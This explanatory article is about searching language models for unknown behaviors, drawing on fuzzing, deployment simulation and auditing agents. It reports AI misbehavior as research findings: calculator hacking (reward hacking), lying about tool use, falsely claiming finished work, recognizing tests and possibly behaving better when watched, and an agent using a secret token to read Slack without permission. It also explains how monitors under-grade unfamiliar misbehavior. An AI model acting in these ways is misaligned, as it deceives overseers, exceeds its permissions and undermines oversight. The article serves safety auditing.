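# Searching a language model for unknown behaviors: sampling without a target

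## What it means to search a model without a target

Auditing a language model means running it on many prompts and checking its responses for behavior that its developer, its users or the public would object to. Developers audit their most capable models before releasing them. In much of this work, the auditor tests for each item on a list of known concerns, such as help with weapons or flattery of the user. In an untargeted search, the auditor looks for problems that are not on the list. The auditor has a model (usually called the target model) and a budget for a certain number of responses, but no description of the failure to look for.

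Many real quirks would never have been on a list of behaviors to test for. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a community list on the forum LessWrong, records that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other small fantasy creatures in their metaphors. In *WeirdChat*, a downloadable catalog of more than 1,300 odd behavior patterns in models, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) describe how DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, which they can't yet explain well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit is limited to "the scenarios the auditor can anticipate".

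### Searching for a behavior that has a name

Looking for a named behavior is a different task, and researchers understand it much better. An early and very clear example is the work of Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, who treated an audit as an optimization problem. The auditor writes a scoring function φ(x, o), which takes a prompt x and an output o and returns a high number when the pair shows the behavior. To look for unprovoked insults, for instance, φ can add up three terms: the prompt starts with a celebrity's name, the prompt is not toxic, and the output is. The search problem is then

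maximize φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

where f(x) is the model's "greedy" completion of x. Greedy means that the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt always gives the same output. Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output. At each position it ranks every possible token with a cheap approximation of the score, computes the exact score for the best few, and keeps the winner.

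On GPT-2, a small model even by the standards of 2023, this search found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities, as well as French prompts that continued in English. The optimizer maximized only what was scored, so many of the prompts were gibberish until Jones and colleagues added a term for natural wording. When they scored toxicity with a neural classifier, the optimizer found text that fooled the classifier without showing the behavior, and they had to use a cruder word-by-word measure instead. The search could also find only what φ described. An auditor looking for French prompts with English completions would have missed a Russian answer to an English question. Jones and colleagues list failures that no single objective can specify among the problems they left unsolved.

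The tools have since improved a great deal. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM, a system that needs only a one-sentence description of a behavior. A second model invents scenarios in which the behavior might appear, plays the user, and scores each conversation from 0 to 10. The extension revises its conversational strategy after each scored round and tilts the target model's word choices toward the behavior. With the same computing time, it raised the average score for encouraging self-harm in the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 51% of the maximum to 100%. Finding examples of a behavior can therefore be fairly easy once someone has described it. Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviors, including the goblin habit, which they could describe because people had already noticed goblins in ChatGPT.

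Sometimes an auditor can name the behavior but doesn't know the contexts in which it occurs. Kane and colleagues studied an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Their own test prompts did not elicit this behavior. Only a large prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that did. Kane and colleagues propose training a small fraction of the model's parameters on examples of the behavior and measuring how readily the model learns it. The auditor then doesn't need to know the context but still has to supply the examples, whereas an untargeted search starts without knowing either the behavior or the context.

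### The fuzzing loop

Software testers have faced this problem for decades, and their main answer is fuzzing, which means testing a program by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed a stream of random characters to another program. The tester doesn't have to know what the bug is, because a crash is enough to show that there is one.

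Purely random characters don't get far, however. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, notes that most such inputs are invalid and that the program rejects them at the door. Many fuzzers therefore start from inputs that work and change them a little, in a loop:

1. Collect some starting inputs, called seeds, such as a valid web address or image file. The set of seeds in use is the corpus.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by deleting a character, inserting one or flipping a bit.
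3. Run the program on the result.
4. Observe what happened. A check that software testers call an oracle decides whether the run broke a rule, and the simplest oracle asks only whether the program crashed. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code the input reached.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus. Go back to step 2.

A black-box fuzzer sees only inputs and outputs, so it has to skip the record of code in step 4 and the whole of step 5. A coverage-guided fuzzer, which Manès and colleagues class as "grey-box", does both. (White-box fuzzers go further and analyze the program's logic to work out which input would reach a given line, at a much higher cost per input.)

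The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter uses a toy program that checks its input one character at a time and crashes if the first four characters are "bad!". With 96 possible characters at each position, random guessing would produce those four about once in 85 million tries. The chapter compares a black-box fuzzer with a coverage-guided one, starting both from the seed "good" and running each for 30,000 inputs. The black-box fuzzer gets only the first letter right, with inputs like "bo", because it goes back to "good" every time. The coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new lines of code and mutates them further, so it can find the correct characters one at a time. It gets from "bo" to "baof" and then to "bad4u", one character short of the crash. In another run, of only 10,000 inputs, it triggers the crash.

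Directed fuzzing, unlike coverage guidance, uses information about where a bug might be. In *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017), Böhme, Pham and colleagues had the tester name particular lines of code in advance, and their fuzzer spent increasing effort on seeds whose runs came close to those lines. They tried it on Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private data and went unnoticed for two years. When pointed at the change that had introduced the flaw, the fuzzer found it in about 19 minutes on average, while a leading white-box tool failed to find it in 24 hours. That speed depended on somebody first picking out the right change, which was a little over 500 lines in a library of almost half a million.

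The same division applies to audits of language models. Directed search chooses the next tests using a score, rule or description that indicates where to expect failures. Jones and colleagues' φ is one such score. Untargeted search runs the rest of the loop without any such guide.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Fuzzing owes much of its success to crashes, which are easy to detect and nearly always indicate a bug. Language models have no equivalent signal. They return fluent text to almost any prompt, and a person, a program or another model has to decide whether that text is a failure. This is hard even for strong models when they have no description of the failure. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by a coding agent that had looked up the correct answer in a project's version history. Claude passed it as "a routine investigation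 step" and recognized the cheating only after being given a report of the problem.

A language model also has no branches to count. A conventional program takes different paths through its code for different inputs, but a language model runs much the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a count of executed lines would be about the same for a recipe and a death threat. Researchers have tried counting other things, such as neurons or topics, but none is as easy to interpret as whether a line of code ran. Without a measure like that, an auditor may not be able to tell when a prompt is close to triggering a behavior. A prompt one word away from the one that triggered DeepSeek's Russian might get an ordinary English reply. BLOOM-WILT uses a judge's score in place of coverage, so that a conversation that scores 4 out of 10 is worth building on. But a judge needs a description of the behavior to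 score partial progress towards it, so the kind of feedback that makes fuzzing fast is most readily available to an auditor who already has one.

Randomness also makes failures harder to find. A tester who finds an input that crashes a program can usually reproduce the crash by running the input again. A language model in ordinary use samples each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a terrible one the next time. When Chowdhury and colleagues drew many responses to the prompts in their catalog, some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. A prompt therefore has a failure rate, and a single clean response is weak evidence that the rate is zero. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but many users never encounter the model in that setting.

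Finally, the inputs have to make sense. A program that crashes on garbage has a bug, since an attacker can send garbage, but a model's strange reply to a garbled prompt is little evidence of what users will see. Skapars and Manino complain that optimized attacks often consist of inputs "no user would type". So the mutation step can't just flip characters; it has to rewrite the prompt and keep it plausible. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a desktop. The loop starts from slightly altered versions of harmless instructions, runs the agent, and refines the wording based on what the agent did. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one refinement. Dropping the quality check on the refined instructions made the wording worse and also substantially lowered the number of failures found.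 The loop can work for language models, at least when the search is trying to produce harm and there is a way to measure progress.

### The worked audit

The arithmetic of random sampling survives too. Suppose each response has the same chance p of showing a behavior, independently of the others. The chance that n responses all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

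For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np). Sampling n = 1/p responses therefore gives a 63% chance of detection, and a 95% chance requires about three times as many.

Suppose an auditor can collect at most 100,000 responses from a model, and collects one for each of 100,000 prompts drawn at random from the use distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. The model has three hidden behaviors, whose rates are round numbers invented for this example.

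| Behavior | Where it occurs | Rate per ordinary response | Expected sightings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Throughout ordinary use | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Practically certain |
| Scattered | In any context | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Clustered | In 30% of responses within one narrow context, which makes up 1 in 50,000 prompts | About 1 in 167,000 | 0.6 | 45% |

Random sampling is enough to find the common behavior. It has close to an even chance of finding each of the other two, and it misses both in about one audit in five. These figures assume a judge that catches every failure. With a judge that catches half, the chances fall to 39% for the scattered behavior and 26% for the clustered one.

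Rates this low still matter because a deployed model, as Skapars and Manino stress, handles orders of magnitude more conversations than any evaluation can simulate. At ten million responses a day, the scattered behavior would appear about 100 times daily and the clustered one about 60 times.

The two rare behaviors look alike in the table but need different remedies. On average, two of the 100,000 prompts fall in the narrow context, and there is an 86% chance that at least one does. So the audit usually includes a prompt that could trigger the behavior, but quite often the sampled response is innocent. Choosing prompts better, or sampling the same prompt again, could raise the odds a lot. For the scattered behavior, no prompt is better than any other, so the auditor can only draw more responses, unless they interfere with how the model picks its words. How much clever searching can help depends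 heavily on whether real failures are clustered or scattered. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives some reason to expect clusters, since it reports that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to draw out the behavior.

### What the auditor has to decide

The auditor first decides where the prompts will come from, because a behavior clustered in a narrow context won't appear if the prompts leave that context out. An auditor who grows new prompts from seeds then decides which seeds to keep. Next, the auditor chooses how many responses to draw from each prompt, since every repeat uses a response that could have gone to a new prompt. The auditor then needs a judge that can flag a failure nobody has described, and a measure of coverage, which is the share of a listed set of units, such as topics, that the tests have reached.

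With those in place, the auditor can consider how to divide the budget. Some can stay with random sampling, and the rest can be split between directed search and a diversity heuristic, a rule that prioritizes tests unlike those already run. Directed search includes an adversarial form, which optimizes prompts to make the model fail as badly or as often as possible. To compare these strategies, researchers train hidden behaviors into a model and count how many each strategy finds.

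The last decision is when to stop, which depends on how likely the next test is to show something new. The Fuzzing Book's chapter *When To Stop Fuzzing* estimates that probability from the tests already run, even when those tests have found nothing.

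## Sampling from real or realistic use

The simplest way to search without a target is to give the model real users' prompts. If the auditor draws these at random, each behavior appears in the sample about as often as in ordinary use, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Random sampling is also the baseline that more sophisticated methods must outperform. It is difficult to do before release, because the model has no users yet whose prompts could be sampled.

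In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on models in the GPT-5 series.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and pick user messages from them uniformly at random. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. What remains is the prefix.
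2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count. If the grader flags 12 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is that 12 in 100,000 real replies will be.
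5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The worked audit assumed that its 100,000 prompts came from the use distribution. A developer can use the first step to approximate that distribution, but the match isn't perfect because the new model adds only one reply to a conversation in which an older model wrote all the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

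The last step matters even to an auditor who doesn't care about forecasts, because nobody can check directly whether a sample contains unknown failures. If known failures appear in the sample about as often as they later appear in real use, the sample probably resembles real use in other ways too.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached.

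The team tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, which is a little weaker than being made in advance. The team registered a first set on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

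The two baselines were OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" and the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Challenging Prompts is a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

Simulation was clearly better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). This slightly overstates simulation's advantage, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so there was no direction to compare. When smaller changes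 are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The rate forecasts were decent. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, however, simulation was closer than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which made the old rates hard to beat as forecasts. Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

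Forecasts from simulation were also more accurate than forecasts from the challenging prompts in 6 of the 9 categories where GPT-5.4 had both. Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

A few of the categories show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
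|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right without requiring an evaluation built from GPT-5.2's known failures. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

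To find the source of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the prompts were real, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated setting, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software and the software ChatGPT uses to generate replies, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for the same kind of check on disallowed content. But by then the simulation had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, and the blinded evidence still came only from GPT-5.4.

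### The one new failure

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which would use its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training in a way its developers didn't intend. An auditor would be unlikely to write a test for such an odd behavior in advance.

This case is also the best evidence that replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviors. The behavior came from the new model, so the old conversations didn't need to contain examples of it, only ordinary requests that happened to trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that it would have found the problem before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

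That one success in one test doesn't tell us much about how sensitive the audit is. The behavior was relatively common, which made it easier to find, and the test was retrospective, so the researchers already knew what the audit should find. The count of new failures also depends partly on audits of the same kind. A failure that an audit missed in both the simulation and real traffic would not be counted as a miss. Users' reactions can expose some of these failures once a model is public, but they aren't available for an audit before release.

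For GPT-5.4, the team made a testable prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The threshold assumes that the audit detects every behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behavior at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 samples. The scattered behavior from the worked audit, at 1 in 100,000, would occur about seven times, so the audit could easily miss it. The audit could also miss a much more frequent behavior if it didn't classify that behavior as misaligned.

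OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test of that weak point, on a monitor for misbehavior by coding agents. The monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, using a prompt that describes the known categories of misbehavior. The researchers removed one category at a time from the prompt and ran the monitor on examples of it. Among the cases that people had graded 3, the monitor graded 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. At the time, OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4. A monitor can therefore detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior but grade it too low for a person to review.

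### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

The calculations for random sampling hold only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use. If it recognizes a test and behaves better, the failure rate p will be lower in the audit than in use. It could even be zero, in which case sampling more responses would not reveal the failure. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

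Real prompts greatly reduce the problem of models recognizing tests, at least in chat. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, simulated use and six groups of conventional evaluations. They had a separate run of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and decide whether it was a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the conventional evaluations. Judging by its written reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to involve people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

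A model that can identify a test when asked may not bring up tests unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks about an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% in a suite of evaluations for scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. An auditor who writes prompts by hand, however varied, may therefore sample only the model's behavior when it detects a test.

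The results are less reassuring for agents that work with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the gap may be due to Astra rather than the simulation, because the original traffic came from a mix of models, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same tasks. That is still nearly four times the rate in the original traffic. These percentages count what models wrote in their reasoning, so they aren't comparable with the 5% from the chat experiment, which came from asking a separate run of the model for a verdict.

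Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol in this simulation, but it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had voiced any suspicion, and the difference remained about as large. This is some evidence against that explanation, although a model can notice a test without writing that it has.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

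Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's logs. The best-studied substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats published anonymously.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An auditor using WildChat would have correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

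The most encouraging result for an untargeted search comes from a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which used WildChat to test five OpenAI models on 19 categories. The old conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in its real deployment, although people had written the prompts about one and a half to two and a half years before the model came out. An outsider could therefore have collected examples of the behavior without private data, but would not necessarily have noticed them.

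The forecasts were rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat is a poor source of such behavior because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

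Sheahan and Carroll also tried a fully open-ended version. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything that seemed misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to draw out serious misbehavior. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

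This agreement could mean that everyday prompts reveal a general tendency that also underlies rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious reading, in which both methods mostly detect common faults such as made-up facts and excessive compliance. They don't know which reading is right. If the cautious one is, the agreement gives no reason to think that 10,000 ordinary prompts would reveal the failures Petri was built to find.

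### What old conversations leave out

Some failures are too rare to find reliably in a sample of practical size. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The scattered and clustered behaviors in the worked audit occur at rates just above that limit, 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 167,000.

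More sampling would help find rare behaviors, but it wouldn't cover uses that are missing from the old traffic. People ask a model for things they think it can do, so a much more capable model, or one with a new tool, will get requests that its predecessor never received. The tests on the GPT-5 series covered fairly small steps from one model to the next, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about large steps.

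The way people use a model changes over time, even without a new model. In a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the weekly variation. Still, the variation is a reason to draw prefixes from the most recent traffic.

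Tools create a harder problem because an agent's next step depends on the files it reads, the web pages it loads and the errors it gets back, and the auditor can't always recreate these. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the audit is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. That model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to network services.

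To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the 50% expected from guessing. The 49.5% figure came after eight rounds of tuning on a particular pair of models. The later figure for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6%.

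The simulated tasks revealed misbehavior. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra received 34 flags of this severity in the 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI cautions that its own engineers' work differs from outside customers' work, so the rates may not apply to them.

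### Sampling more where failures seem likely

For failures that are too rare, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling. The auditor divides real use into groups, called strata, and samples more heavily from those where trouble seems likely. The sample no longer resembles real use, so the auditor has to correct the estimate by giving each stratum the weight it has in reality:

overall failure rate = sum over strata of (share of real use × failure rate within the stratum)

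Suppose that the clustered behavior occurs in a narrow context that makes up 1 in 50,000 prompts, and that this context falls within a broader topic, such as tenancy disputes, that makes up 1% of use. The auditor doesn't know about the behavior but suspects that legal trouble deserves a closer look, and so takes half of the draws, 50,000, from this topic. The narrow context makes up 1 in 500 prompts within the topic, so the 50,000 draws contain about 100 such prompts and, at a failure rate of 30%, produce about 30 failures.

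| Stratum | Share of real use | Responses | Expected failures | Rate within stratum | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy disputes | 1% | 50,000 | 30 | 60 in 100,000 | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor is now practically certain to see the behavior, instead of having a 45% chance. Dividing the 30 failures by all 100,000 responses would give a rate of 30 in 100,000, which is 50 times too high. Applying the weights corrects this to 0.6 in 100,000, or 1 in 167,000.

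However, the weights have to be right. If the auditor believes that tenancy disputes make up 2% of use when the true figure is 1%, the estimate doubles. Oversampling one topic also leaves fewer samples for the others. If the same kind of cluster had been in another topic, the chance of seeing it would have dropped from 45% to about 26%. A single failure found there would also have given a poor estimate, because each failure outside the oversampled topic adds about 2 in 100,000 to the estimated rate, more than three times the behavior's true rate. The chance of finding the scattered behavior, which is equally likely in any context, would not change.

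## Choosing the seeds

An auditor can start from chosen prompts and build variations on them instead of waiting for a rare context to turn up in a random sample. Variations usually stay close to the original, so the starting prompts largely determine what the search can reach. For example, an audit that starts from recipes could run for a very long time before it produced a prompt about a tenancy dispute.

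Software testers have measured how much the starting point matters. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier experiment on readelf, a program that displays the contents of a common type of program file. When the fuzzer AFLFast started from arbitrary text characters, which fail readelf's first checks, it reached less than 1% of the program's code in ten hours. When it started from one valid file, it reached about 38%. Starting from 366 varied files made little further difference to AFLFast, but AFL++, a more advanced fuzzer, reached about 60% of the code from the same set.

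### Six ways to start a fuzzer

The main experiment used over 33 years of processor time. Herrera and colleagues collected almost 2.9 million files in 14 formats and kept about a million after removing duplicates and very large files. They then ran fuzzers from six kinds of corpus:

- the whole collection for a format, which could be as large as 120,000 files
- an "empty" seed, meaning an empty file or just enough bytes to pass the program's first checks
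- the seeds supplied with a benchmark
- three reduced versions of the collection, made with the tools Minset, afl-cmin and OptiMin

Results vary a lot from one run to the next, so they ran each combination thirty times, for 18 hours each time.

The reduced corpora did best overall, and the choice of tool used to produce them made no significant difference. The whole collection was sometimes too big to be useful. On guetzli, an image compressor, neither of the two fuzzers tested could run all 120,000 files even once in 18 hours, so they never started mutating them. Fuzzing with each reduced corpus found the bug in guetzli.

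The empty seed reached about half as much code as the other corpora and was the most likely to miss a bug. But it was the fastest, or joint fastest, for 21 of the 41 bugs it did find, so good seeds can make some bugs harder to detect. One of the 21 was an infinite loop in libtiff, an image library. Fuzzers found it in 11 of 30 runs from the empty seed, never from the whole collection or the Minset corpus, and only once from each of the others. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutating a valid image tends to break its internal list of directories, while a fuzzer starting from the empty seed can build a malformed list that loops back on itself.

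The seeds supplied with Magma, a benchmark of programs with known bugs, triggered 21 of the 25 bugs that anyone found there. However, the seeds included files that developers had made to test for three of those bugs, and an auditor looking for unknown failures has no such files.

Herrera and colleagues recommend collecting a large, varied corpus, reducing it, and reporting exactly which seeds were used. They also suggest an extra run from the empty seed to find shallow bugs quickly, but advise against relying on that seed in industrial-scale campaigns.

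### Reducing a corpus

Large seed collections can contain a lot of repetition. The public corpus for Suricata, a network security program, had 62,726 seeds, and half of them were exact copies. After removing the copies, Herrera and colleagues ran afl-cmin, which left 145 seeds that together reached the same code as the full corpus.

Finding the smallest such subset is an example of the set-cover problem. If Φ(s) is the set of code branches that seed s reaches, and F is the set that the whole corpus reaches, the task is to find the smallest group of seeds whose sets Φ(s) together make up F. Suppose there are five seeds and six branches:

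| Seed | Branches reached |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 1, 2 |
| E | 6 |

A greedy method picks, at each step, the seed that adds the most new branches. It starts with A, which leaves branches 5 and 6 unreached. It then adds B for branch 5 and either C or E for branch 6, ending with three seeds. But B and C alone reach all six branches. No single seed does, so two is the minimum.

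Checking every combination is impractical with thousands of seeds, so most tools use a greedy method. OptiMin, by Herrera and colleagues, instead passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which finds the exact answer in a little over two minutes on average. Minset's greedy method chose sets that were only about five seeds larger.

Reducing a set of seeds this way preserves only what is measured. Both methods drop seed D because it adds no branches, even if one small change to it would cause a crash. Herrera and colleagues compare the process to "lossy compression". The loss could be worse in an audit of a language model, because the model has no code branches to count.

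A fuzzer also saves new seeds as it runs, so a corpus that was small at the start can grow to tens of thousands. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RandSet*, reduce the corpus again every time the fuzzer picks a seed. A greedy method would keep returning the same few seeds whenever the search got stuck, because nothing in the corpus would have changed. RandSet avoids this by shuffling:

1. Put all the seeds in random order.
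2. Go through them once, keeping each seed that reaches something no kept seed has reached.
3. Stop when the kept seeds reach everything that the full corpus reaches.
4. Mutate the newest seed in this subset, run the results, and shuffle again.

With the five seeds above, an order that begins with B and C gives a subset of two seeds, the minimum. The order D, A, E, B, C gives four (D, A, E and B). Every seed has a chance of being in the subset, but the subset is not always the smallest possible.

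RandSet also ignores code that the fuzzer has finished exploring, counting only points in the program with at least one untried next step. This is the main reason its subsets are so small. They averaged 4.03% of the corpus on 15 standalone programs and 5.99% on 19 programs from the FuzzBench benchmark, compared with 12.27% and 14.58% for greedy reduction.

Adding RandSet to AFL++ increased the amount of code reached by 16.58% on the standalone programs and 3.57% on FuzzBench. On Magma, AFL++ with RandSet triggered 48 bugs over five runs, compared with 41 for ordinary AFL++ and 38 for AFL++ with greedy reduction. These differences are small but suggest that reusing the same reduced set of seeds throughout a search can be worse than using the full set.

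The worked audit shows why. Suppose the auditor has a list of 500 topics, including tenancy disputes, and gives each topic 200 of the 100,000 responses. As before, 1 in 500 tenancy prompts triggers the clustered behavior 30% of the time.

| Tenancy prompts used | Expected sightings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt 200 times | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| A new prompt each time | 0.12 | 11% |

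Both versions cover all 500 topics and have the same expected number of sightings. With a single prompt, though, the auditor would either see the behavior about 60 times or, far more likely, never see it. Changing the prompt spreads the expected sightings over many more audits, so any one audit is more likely to find the behavior.

Even 11% is well below the 45% chance with plain random sampling. Tenancy disputes make up 1% of real use, so random sampling would give them about 1,000 responses instead of 200. Sampling all topics equally improves the odds of finding failures in unpopular topics but reduces them for popular ones.

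### Seeds for an auditing agent

An auditing agent is a model that plans and runs tests on another model. In Petri, the open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a seed is an instruction to the agent in ordinary English. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's documentation, gives an example in which the agent plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to win the target's support for destructive plans. The audit then goes as follows:

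1. The auditor model plans the scenario, writes a system prompt for the target and invents any tools that the scenario needs. It sends a first message, perhaps from someone who has been up for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada.
2. The target replies. It can see the conversation and its tools but not the seed.
3. The auditor writes the next message or makes up the result of a tool call. It can also return to an earlier point and try something softer, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip.
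4. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and explains each score.

One seed can therefore produce many different conversations. But a seed like this one specifies the behavior to look for, which makes the audit closer to a directed search. The search is untargeted mostly when someone reads the transcripts, which Anthropic recommends doing as well as looking at the scores.

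Petri's first release reported results from 111 seeds, which Anthropic described as too few to explore many possible edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January, for a total of 181. The new seeds included collusion between agents and situations where the target receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

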